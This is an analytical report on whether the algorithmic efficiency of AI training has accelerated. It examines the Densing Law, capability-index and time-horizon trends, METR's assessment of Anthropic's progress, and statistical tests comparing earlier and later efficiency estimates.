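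The journal version of the Densing Law paper covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and finds that density doubles every 3.5 months, or 11× a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. With 22 more models and a longer window than the earlier version, the log growth rate fell from 2.67 to 2.38. Tsinghua University still lists an acceleration after ChatGPT among the findings, but the lower rate does not suggest that growth kept accelerating.

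A larger problem is that density does not account for training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute its growth largely to more and better training data. LLaMA was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3, released 14 months later, on 15 trillion. Over 14 months, the density trend implies about a 21-fold fall in the parameters needed for a given score. If training data for the models that set the trend grew by the same factor of 10.7 as Meta's, the training compute needed for that score fell only about twofold, which is 1.8× a year, compared with 14× a year for parameters.

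By the same calculation, longer training could easily account for the steeper slope. The yearly log growth rate of density was 0.91 higher after ChatGPT's release than before. Meta's training data grew at a log rate of 2.07 a year, or 7.9×. If the training data for leading models grew by less than about 3.2× a year before ChatGPT, the increase in data growth would be enough to explain the entire acceleration in density, with no change in training efficiency. This test is rough because Meta's models may not represent those of other companies.

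Developers had a reason to make this change around the time of the break. The Chinchilla result, published eight months before ChatGPT, favoured smaller models trained on more data. Once many people were using language models, running costs became a bigger concern than training costs, and developers went further and trained small models on far more data than would minimise training compute. Xiao and colleagues name the growing number of good small models as one cause of the faster growth, along with higher investment. Both the increase in small models and their longer training affect a trend fitted to the densest model at each date.

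Distillation seems to affect the density trend less than it affects prices. The team compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others, including small versions of Llama 3.1, were less dense, perhaps because their developers did not train them long enough after compression. But Gemma-2-9B was one of the densest models in the study, so distillation did affect the upper end of the trend.

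Density growth also depends on what the benchmark tests. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to obscure details such as the founding years of little-known institutions. A model cannot work out such facts, so it has to store them in its parameters. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer ones did hardly better than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the Densing Law predicts 1.29 points.

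Li concludes that better training gives models more reasoning and other skills per parameter but not more facts. The questions were chosen to be hard to compress, so the result doesn't contradict rapid growth on benchmarks such as MMLU. But it means that shifting tests from knowledge towards reasoning would by itself make density appear to grow faster.

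## Faster capability growth since 2024 and what it implies for efficiency

Researchers can measure how fast the best available model improves without knowing its training compute, size or running costs. By several such measures, improvement has been faster since 2024. If training compute did not also start growing faster, better methods should account for the difference. But inferring faster efficiency growth from faster capability growth requires several other assumptions, most of which may not hold for reasoning models.

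### The break in the capability index

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of capability growth among models that were the most capable when released. They fitted two straight lines to the scores on their capability index and estimated the breakpoint from the data as April 2024. The index rose by 0.352 a year before that date and by 0.689 a year after it, 1.95 times as fast. Their threshold for detecting an acceleration was a ratio of 2, so this increase fell just short.

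They also tried the detector on simulated scores. When the simulated pace doubled for every model, the detector usually detected the change within two or three months. When the pace never changed, it still reported a doubling in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. A ratio of 1.95 is even easier to reach by chance than a ratio of 2, so the April 2024 result is weak evidence by itself. The team recommends using the detector only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

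Later data make chance a less likely explanation. Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 points on the new one. The table shows three fits on the new scale.

| Fit | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
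|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021, before and after April 2024 | about 8 | about 15 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, non-reasoning models and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

The earlier rate is less certain. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, but if the data start in 2023, the first record is GPT-4, which no model clearly surpassed for about a year. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, at 126.5. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain over that year could have been several points or nothing. Part of the measured acceleration may be a recovery from one slow year.

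The later rate roughly held through September 2026. Epoch AI describes the best reasoning models as improving linearly from September 2024, at 14 points a year. Extending that line from the score of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, at 136.6 gives about 165 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index that month with 166, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI links the break to the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, but the break falls in April 2024, five months before o1 was released. The method may explain some of this gap, because two lines that have to meet at the breakpoint cannot show a sudden jump. The closest fit bends upwards before the jump and rises too steeply after it.

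But progress also sped up among models that don't write out their reasoning. On Epoch AI's index, the best of them gained 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then another 10 points in the less than 11 months to the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The rate rose from 1.3 to 11 points a year. The first rate is very uncertain because the interval around GPT-4's score is wide, but the second still suggests that progress became faster.

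### Four metrics in April 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more thorough test on four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding benchmark that allows five attempts at a working program and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, tested its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises flexible curves that follow past scores closely but predict badly.

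On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. The conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that interpolates between record scores so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

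WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at WeirdML's restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in trend reliably.

The three measures that agree are not independent. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their index explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, and some of the mathematics benchmarks also feed into the index. All three are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

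### Time horizons

In early 2026, METR revised its estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. This update, Time Horizon 1.1, added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

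| Estimate | Doubling time | Log growth rate per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.1, 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 1.29 | 3.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 1.93 | 6.9× |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 2.31 | 10× |

Time horizons grew 50% faster on the log scale in the three years after 2023 than over the whole seven-year period, which includes those three years. If both rates were simple averages, the doubling time before 2023 would have been about ten months. This estimate is rough because few models date from before 2023.

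The November figure, a doubling time of 110 days, does not clearly show a further speed-up. It lies just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days for the years since 2023, and METR changed the tasks between the two updates. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in time horizons to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%, which is later and smaller than the 90% acceleration in its own index.

The November update also included tasks that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results measure the level of ability rather than its growth, but they show how much the time-horizon trend depends on the type of task.

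### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These trends are all based on public models, but METR's November 2026 assessment also drew on unreleased ones. From August to October, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

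Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of capability growth on well-specified tasks, not of efficiency. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

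The comparison period begins around the time of the 2024 break. The two results describe different groups of models, so multiplying them does not show that progress is now four times as fast as in 2023. When METR included all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

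The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in a comment on the METR assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On this account, the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, which then led the field, and Anthropic's models had no break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale reasoning training arriving later.

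Epoch AI's scores partly support this. Anthropic's best public models gained about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), with no clear break in 2024. But 13 points a year is close to the 14 that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models generally, so if the same speedup came later for Anthropic, its pace would have to rise well above the one other developers reached.

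The speedup measured from the public scores also depends on which model ends the series. Anthropic gained 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which is 1.7 times its earlier pace. Extending the series to Claude Fable 5.1, which had 164 points by mid-September, lowers the gain to 18 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raises the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the points well. METR's data thus seem to rule out a jump alone, but the size of the lasting change remains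 uncertain.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Better methods would then be the main remaining explanation. METR saw internal estimates of algorithmic progress that bear directly on this, but Anthropic redacted them, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

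### From capability to efficiency

The capability index allows a rough calculation of what the 2024 break implies. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then

g = s/k − c.

Here g and c are the log growth rates of efficiency and training compute, and s is the yearly rise in the index. As before, k is the rise in capability when compute grows by a factor of e and methods stay the same.

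The table combines Ho, Denain and colleagues' slopes before and after April 2024 with an assumed growth in training compute of 4.5× a year throughout (so c = 1.50). The resulting rates are illustrative, and none of the studies reports them.

| k | Efficiency growth before | Efficiency growth after | Rise in log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.3× | 7× | 1.7 |
| 0.168 (average) | 1.8× | 13× | 2.0 |
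| 0.12 | 4× | 69× | 2.8 |

With the average k, the log growth rate of efficiency is 0.352/0.168 − 1.50 = 0.59 before the break and 0.689/0.168 − 1.50 = 2.60 after it. Capability grew about twice as fast after the break, but the log growth rate of efficiency more than quadrupled, because the contribution from compute is 1.50 in both periods and the whole increase is therefore attributed to efficiency.

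The slopes are also uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.55 a year for the whole period, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. With k at 0.168, this interval alone converts to efficiency growth of 3× to 12× a year. The slopes on either side of the breakpoint are even less certain because each is based on fewer models.

Other measures of capability give different figures. Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models convert to efficiency growth of 1.0× and 7× a year. Growth of 1.0× would mean that the methods behind non-reasoning models did not improve. Almost all other evidence contradicts this, which suggests that the assumed k or compute growth is wrong for those models.

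The calculation for time horizons replaces k with 0.454, the constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. This converts METR's rates to about 4× a year for 2019–2025, 16× since 2023 and 36× for the November update. Like the calculation from the index, it suggests a large acceleration and magnifies any error in the constant.

The assessment of Anthropic raises the same issue. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, discusses it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She points out that if overall capability growth doubles and compute growth does not change, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Effective compute grows at a log rate of c + g, so doubling this while c stays fixed requires a new efficiency rate of

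2(c + g) − c = 2g + c.

Cotra's range fits a starting point where efficiency grows at least as fast as training compute. If efficiency instead started at 3× a year (g = 1.10) and compute grew 4.5× a year, g would rise to 3.70, or about 40× a year. METR's wider range gives an almost useless estimate, because a 1.3-fold acceleration in capability would imply efficiency growth of 6.5× a year and a threefold acceleration about 550×.

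Such large figures are a reason to doubt the formula. Tadepalli's model of AI research separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that given compute can do on tasks already automated. Developers may have made models much more capable on certain tasks without equally reducing the compute needed for everything else.

### How the result changes under other assumptions

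The next table changes one part of the calculation at a time, starting from a k of 0.168 and compute growth of 4.5× a year. The last row combines two changes. These are again illustrations, using figures from several sources.

| Assumption | Efficiency growth before | Efficiency growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 1.8× | 13× |
| Compute grew 5.3× a year before the break and 3× after | 1.5× | 20× |
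| Compute of record-setting models grew 2× a year before the break | 4× | 13× |
| k rose to 0.33 after the break | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| Reasoning brought a one-time gain of 6 index points | 1.8× | 4.4× |
| Growth in reinforcement-learning compute counts as compute | 1.8× | 4.3× |
| One-time gain and reinforcement-learning compute together | 1.8× | 1.4× |

Epoch AI found that training compute grew 5.3× a year (90% interval 4.9× to 5.7×) among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when released. Growth among these leading models had slowed to match the trend for AI models in general. For that general trend, Epoch AI found that no alternative fit the data robustly better than steady exponential growth, although it could not rule out an acceleration. The data on leading models run from 2010 to May 2024, a month after the breakpoint, so they cannot show how compute grew afterward.

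Evidence about the later period is less direct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that spending on computing is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Spending and chip sales include computing used to run models as well as train them, so neither figure measures the growth of training compute. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

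Faster growth in training compute is therefore unlikely to explain the break. If efficiency had kept growing 1.8× a year, compute would have had to grow 33× a year after April 2024 to produce the break. If compute growth instead slowed to 3× a year, efficiency must have accelerated even more than originally calculated.

The assumption that compute grew 4.5× a year is more doubtful for the period before the break. The formula uses the compute of record-setting models, which may grow more slowly than the compute of the largest models. Between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the index rose so little that compute growth of 4.5× a year would imply a 70% yearly fall in efficiency. More likely, record-setting models used little more compute than GPT-4, or GPT-4's score is too high. If the compute of record-setting models grew only 2× a year before the break, efficiency was already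 growing 4× a year, and the later acceleration is smaller.

The estimated acceleration assumes a constant k, and doubling k after the break removes it completely. The estimates of k come from models that score between about 96 and 129 points on Epoch AI's index, but most of the record-setting models since the break score above that range. None of the studies measures k for reasoning models. Doing so would require a family of reasoning models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute.

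k might be larger at the top of the capability scale for two reasons. Newer methods may benefit more from extra compute, so that the efficiency gain depends on the amount of compute and a single yearly rate cannot describe it. The top of the scale may also be stretched. Ho, Denain and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Models that do well on those benchmarks could then receive capability scores that are too high, and extra compute would seem to produce a larger improvement there than lower on the scale.

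Two pairs of models indicate how many index points reasoning adds. DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which was released less than a month earlier. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points more than the ordinary one. A one-time gain of 6 points, spread over the 16 months from the breakpoint to GPT-5, accounts for 4.5 points of the yearly rise. Removing it lowers efficiency growth after the break from 13× to 4.4× a year.

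**Reinforcement-learning compute.** The original calculation leaves out any compute that developers added after pretraining. Ord estimated that the expansion of reinforcement learning between o1 and GPT-5 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 4.6. Over the same 16 months, that amounts to extra compute growth of 3.1× a year, which lowers the estimate of efficiency growth to 4.3× a year. Because Ord's estimate is very uncertain, the correction could easily be too large or too small.

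Together, the two corrections more than remove the acceleration. The one-time gain came with the first reasoning models and Ord's estimate covers the expansion afterwards, so the corrections apply to different events. Both use rough figures, and a result of 1.4× a year is no more reliable than one of 13×. But their sizes are plausible, so the faster growth in capability does not show that efficiency also grew faster.

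Part of the one-time gain comes from longer answers, and models may have kept improving by using more compute per answer. The formula includes only training compute, so it counts any resulting rise in scores as greater efficiency. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version, scores 143.6, only a point more than the original o1 did in December 2024. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 versions equals about a year of progress at the rate since 2024, although they may differ in more than answer length.

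**Tasks suited to training.** The calculation also assumes that the index measures general capability. If reinforcement learning has mainly improved coding and mathematics, the result applies only to those tasks. Progress on WeirdML was steady, so the same formula would show faster efficiency growth there only if compute growth had slowed.

Data from everyday research work suggest slower progress outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons predicted from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend. Internal tasks are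 less standardised than benchmark tasks, and a few months are too short to establish a trend. But if the gap is widening, efficiency on practical research work has grown more slowly than the index implies.

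## Testing whether the later rates are higher than the earlier ones

Faster capability growth does not show that efficiency growth also sped up, so this section compares the efficiency estimates directly. The table lists the main estimates in order of the periods they cover. All rates are growth rates in natural logs, so 0.69 means 2× a year, 1.10 means 3× and 2.30 means 10×.

| Estimate | Window | Domain | Method | What is counted | Log growth rate | Interval |
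|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Images | Retraining | Training compute, fixed data | 0.52 | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Images | Statistical fit | Training compute | 0.92 | 0.33–2.08 (95%) |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Language | Small experiments, extrapolated | Pretraining, fixed data | 0.74 | 0.56–0.95 (range of assumptions) |
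| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, preprint | 2012–2023 | Language | Statistical fit | Pretraining, with data | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, conference version | 2012–2023 | Language | Statistical fit | Pretraining, with data | 1.36 | 0.56–3.47 (95%) |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Language | Small experiments | Pretraining, with data | 0.45 | None |
| Gundlach, from the NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | Language | Speed contest | Training time, fixed data | 0.47 | None |
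| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 2019–2026 | Language | Fixed target | Training time | 0.94 | None |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2019–2025 | Language | Fit to time horizons | Data and some post-training | 1.27 | 0.67–3.61 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Language | Regression | Data and some post-training, no reasoning models | 1.24 | None |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 2023–2025 | Language | Fit to capability index | Data and some post-training | 1.79 | 0.69–3.91 (across model families) |
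| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | 2023–2025 | Language | Regression on compute and date | Data and some post-training | 3.00 | 1.95–3.69 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct check | 2023–2025 | Language | Least-compute records | Data and some post-training | 2.30 | 0.69–5.99 (full range) |
| Scher, median | 2023–2025 | Language | Least-compute records | Data, distillation and some post-training | 2.77 | 0.69–5.30 (80%, judgement) |
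| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | 2023–2025 | Language | Capability per parameter | Model size, not training compute | 2.38 | None |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Language | Prices, less hardware gains | Running cost | 1.17 | 0.43–1.91 (90%) |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Early 2026 | Language | Judgement | All training | 2.30 | 0.69–3.91 (80%) |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a 700-fold fall in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss. Training time also falls with faster chips, which may be why this rate is twice the one Gundlach derived from the speedrun.

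Writers often merge such estimates into one range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3× to 60× a year as the historical rate. The low end comes from a study of 2012–2023 and the high end from Scher's study of 2023–2025, so a reader cannot tell whether the range reflects uncertainty or a change over time.

Later windows tend to have higher rates, but the rates depend more on the method than on the date. Among windows that begin in 2019 or later, the rates range from 0.45 to 3.00, a factor of nearly seven, whereas the main estimates from the two Ho studies, for the years before and after 2023, differ by a factor of only 1.8.

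Comparing estimates made in similar ways does not give a consistent answer either. The fixed-target rates are 0.52 for images and 0.47 for the speedrun, which suggests no acceleration, while the least-compute records suggest a large one. For 2019–2023, the conference version of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.50 and 0.71 for the two models used as targets, compared with 2.30 and 2.77 in the later studies. But the earlier records are for text prediction and the later ones for benchmark scores, and one of the preprint's earlier targets gave a higher rate, 1.41.

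### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the heavy overlap in the table does not show that the rates are the same. Suppose two independent studies each have a standard error of s, so each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its estimate. The intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, because the two errors partly cancel on average. A difference of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s, is therefore enough for significance at the 5% level.

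Two growth rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. For example, rates of 1.00 and 1.65, each with a standard error of 0.20, have overlapping intervals of 0.61–1.39 and 1.26–2.04, but the difference between them is 2.3 times its standard error, which is statistically significant. The correct test uses a confidence interval for the difference.

### The two main language-model studies

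The most comparable earlier and later studies are the preprint by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covers 2012–2023, and the study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose main estimate covers models released since 2023. The two periods barely overlap, and both studies use statistical fits to published models and include gains from better data.

The intervals for both rates are lopsided. The preprint's interval extends 0.41 below its central rate and 0.86 above it. In proportional terms it is nearly even, since the central rate is 1.7 times the lower end and the upper end is 1.9 times the central rate. The test therefore works better on the logarithm of the log growth rate, where it asks how many times faster progress became. The standard error on this scale is approximately

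s = (ln upper − ln lower)/3.92,

and the test statistic is

z = ln(g2/g1)/√(s1² + s2²).

The preprint's interval of 0.58 to 1.85 gives s1 = 0.30, and the later interval of 0.69 to 3.91 gives s2 = 0.44. The ratio of the rates is 1.79/0.99 = 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.59. The standard error of the difference in logarithms is 0.53, so z is about 1.1, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

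The 95% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one runs from 0.6 to 5.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a slowdown of about 40% to a fivefold speed-up, including no change.

The published estimates for the earlier period have changed since the preprint. Epoch AI still lists a central figure of 3× a year, but with an interval of 1.5× to 64×, recalculated with updated data. Epoch AI also notes that Whitfill found a bug in the code, which did not change the numbers much. The next table repeats the test with each version of the estimates.

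| Version of the earlier estimate | Earlier rate (95% interval) | Later rate ÷ earlier rate (95% interval) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred fit | 0.99 (0.58–1.85) | 1.8 (0.6–5.1) | 1.1 |
| Conference version, preferred fit | 1.36 (0.56–3.47) | 1.3 (0.4–4.6) | 0.4 |
| Conference version, all main fits | 1.11 (0.34–9.24) | 1.6 (0.2–10) | 0.5 |
| Epoch AI's list | 1.10 (0.41–4.16) | 1.6 (0.4–7.0) | 0.7 |

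Treating the narrower range of 1.7 to 22.5 months in the conference paper's main text as a 95% interval raises z in the third row only to 0.6. The preprint therefore gives the strongest of the four cases for acceleration, but that case is still weak.

The later interval also has two published versions. Epoch AI's list gives 2× to 50× a year, while the text of Ho, Denain and colleagues gives 1× to 50×. The ratio test can't use the second version, because growth of 1× a year is a log growth rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Subtracting the log growth rates instead gives a difference of 0.80, with a 95% interval of about −1.3 to 2.9 and a z of 0.8.

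The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on k, which measures how much extra compute raises capability. The difference between the later rate and the preprint's has a z of 1.2 with k from the first LLaMA family, 0.6 with k from LLaMA 2, and 3.4 with k from LLaMA 3.1. The last would be strong evidence of acceleration if k were known exactly, but the team distrusts the LLaMA 3.1 value. With k from all models of known compute, the later rate is 0.99, identical to the preprint's.

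### How large a change the test could detect

A test this imprecise would miss most plausible accelerations. With a standard error of 0.53, it would detect a true doubling of the log growth rate only about 26% of the time. The log growth rate would have to rise 2.8-fold for a 50% chance of detection, which would take the preprint's 2.7× a year to 16×. For the usual target of an 80% chance, it would have to rise about 4.4-fold, which would mean about 80× a year.

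Better data on recent models would not be enough, because the preprint's error would leave only a 65% chance of detecting a doubling even if the later rate were known exactly. An 80% chance would require the upper end of each study's 95% interval to be no more than about twice the lower end, if both studies were equally precise. The upper end is now 3.2 times the lower end in the preprint and 5.6 times in the later study. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, each study would need between four and five times as many models.

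### What the intervals leave out

The calculation treats the later range of 2× to 50× as an ordinary 95% interval, but that range spans three separate intervals, one for each LLaMA family. No standard formula relates such a span to sampling error, so the z of 1.1 is only a guide.

Other ranges are personal judgements. Scher's 80% interval of 2× to 200×, centred on 20×, is a forecast for the year after the data end. Putting it into the same formula gives a z of 1.3 against the preprint, but this compares an opinion about a single year with a measurement covering eleven years. Anson Ho's range of 2× to 50× has the same limitation.

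Every estimate in the table for a window that starts in late 2022 or later is above 0.99. The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Scher used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, as did Ho, Denain and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues took some benchmark scores from Epoch AI, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues relied on its tests. If Epoch AI has overestimated the compute of an important 2023 model, that error makes several of the later rates too high.

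Errors shared by the earlier and later studies have the opposite effect on the test. Anson Ho was a lead author of both, and the same habits in estimating compute could bias both rates in the same direction. Such errors partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the formula above overstates the standard error of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, z would rise from 1.1 to 1.5. It would reach 1.96 only with a correlation above about 0.7, which seems unlikely because the studies use mostly different models and measures of performance.

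Choosing the dividing date after looking at the data also makes a change seem more significant than it is. If a researcher tests five dates at the 5% level and there is no real change at any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is as high as 23%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried five dates, and only 2017 stood out. The problem is worse for the April 2024 break in the capability index, because the fitting procedure searched for the date. Splitting the evidence at 2023 is safer, since one study ends and the other begins there, but people may be making the comparison only because recent rates looked high.

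Only the later study includes gains from post-training, and no statistical correction for these problems can remove that difference. Removing a single tenfold gain for reasoning from the later rate lowers its ratio to the preprint's rate from 1.8 to 0.9, which eliminates the apparent acceleration.

### Image classifiers

The image estimates need a separate comparison, because nothing suggests that image and language methods improve at the same pace. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 0.52 has no interval, but it falls within the interval of 0.33 to 2.08 for Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.92.

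Treating the retraining result of 0.52 as exact gives a ratio of 1.8, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 4.4 and a z of 1.2. This overstates the evidence for a difference, because the retraining result also depends on training details and on the dates chosen.

Even a statistically significant difference would be weak evidence of acceleration, because the later window contains all of the earlier one and the two studies used different methods.

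*From AGI to ASI* suggests that language models may have improved faster than image classifiers, but with more uncertainty. The central rates, 0.99 and 0.92, differ by 0.07, which is a small fraction of the width of either interval.

### A single rate for all periods

Tadepalli instead pools four estimates into one rate and uses it to judge whether AI research could accelerate itself without more hardware.

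| Estimate | Log growth rate | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 0.585 |
| Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 0.165 |
| Image classification, 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 1/6 | 0.153 |
| Scale-independent changes, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.015 |
| Pooled rate | | | 0.92 |

The price estimate gets half the weight because the model is about the cost of running AI researchers, not training them. The last estimate includes only the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute to changes that help equally at every scale.

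Tadepalli calculates an interval by averaging the standard errors of the four estimates on the log scale, using the same weights. The fourth estimate has no published interval, so Tadepalli uses the standard error of the pretraining estimate for it. The average is 0.40, which gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, or 1.5× to 7.5× a year. This method does not measure the disagreement among the sources, whose highest rate is 13 times the lowest.

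The pooled rate depends on the sources and formula used. Without the scale-independent estimate, the other three average 1.08, or 3.0× a year. A log-linear pool, which gives more weight to precise estimates, would give about 0.54, or 1.7× a year. Tadepalli rejects that method because it would give the scale-independent estimate extra weight for precision that came from elsewhere.

Pooling also assumes that all four studies measure the same constant rate and differ only because of error or imperfect methods. If efficiency growth sped up after 2023, the pooled figure would be an average of slow and fast periods, too high for the 2010s and too low for today. It cannot be used as evidence against acceleration, because the calculation already assumes a constant rate.

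For capability, by contrast, the paper uses only the time-horizon trend since 2023, a log growth rate of 1.93, on the grounds that this better matches the period in which developers have used AI for research. Applying the same reasoning to efficiency would exclude three of the four sources. Tadepalli acknowledges that the growth rates in the model cover different periods and could affect its conclusions.

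The choice of rate has large consequences because, in the model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if efficiency grows faster than research staff, whose log growth rate is 0.86. The pooled rate is barely above that threshold, at 1.07 times staff growth. The capability-index rate of 1.79 would be 2.1 times staff growth, although it measures training efficiency. In the simulations, acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

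### The case that progress has sped up

There is a case for a recent speed-up even without a significant difference between two studies. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024, while growth in training compute has, if anything, slowed, so better software is the natural explanation. A plausible cause is post-training, which barely existed before 2022 and expanded greatly in 2024 through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The familiar estimate of 3× a year covers only pretraining, so it leaves out post-training, the part of the process that changed most.

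Under this argument, pretraining may still be improving at about 3× a year, and the acceleration comes from adding a second source of gains. Anson Ho is more cautious in Epoch AI's newsletter because he is unsure how fast progress was before the recent rise in post-training.

The statistical test does not contradict the argument. If someone starts with no view about the ratio of the two rates and takes the published intervals at face value, a z of 1.1 implies a probability of about 87% that the later rate is higher. With the other versions of the earlier estimate, the probability is between 67% and 75%. "Probably faster" is a fair reading of these results, although none is statistically significant by the usual standard.

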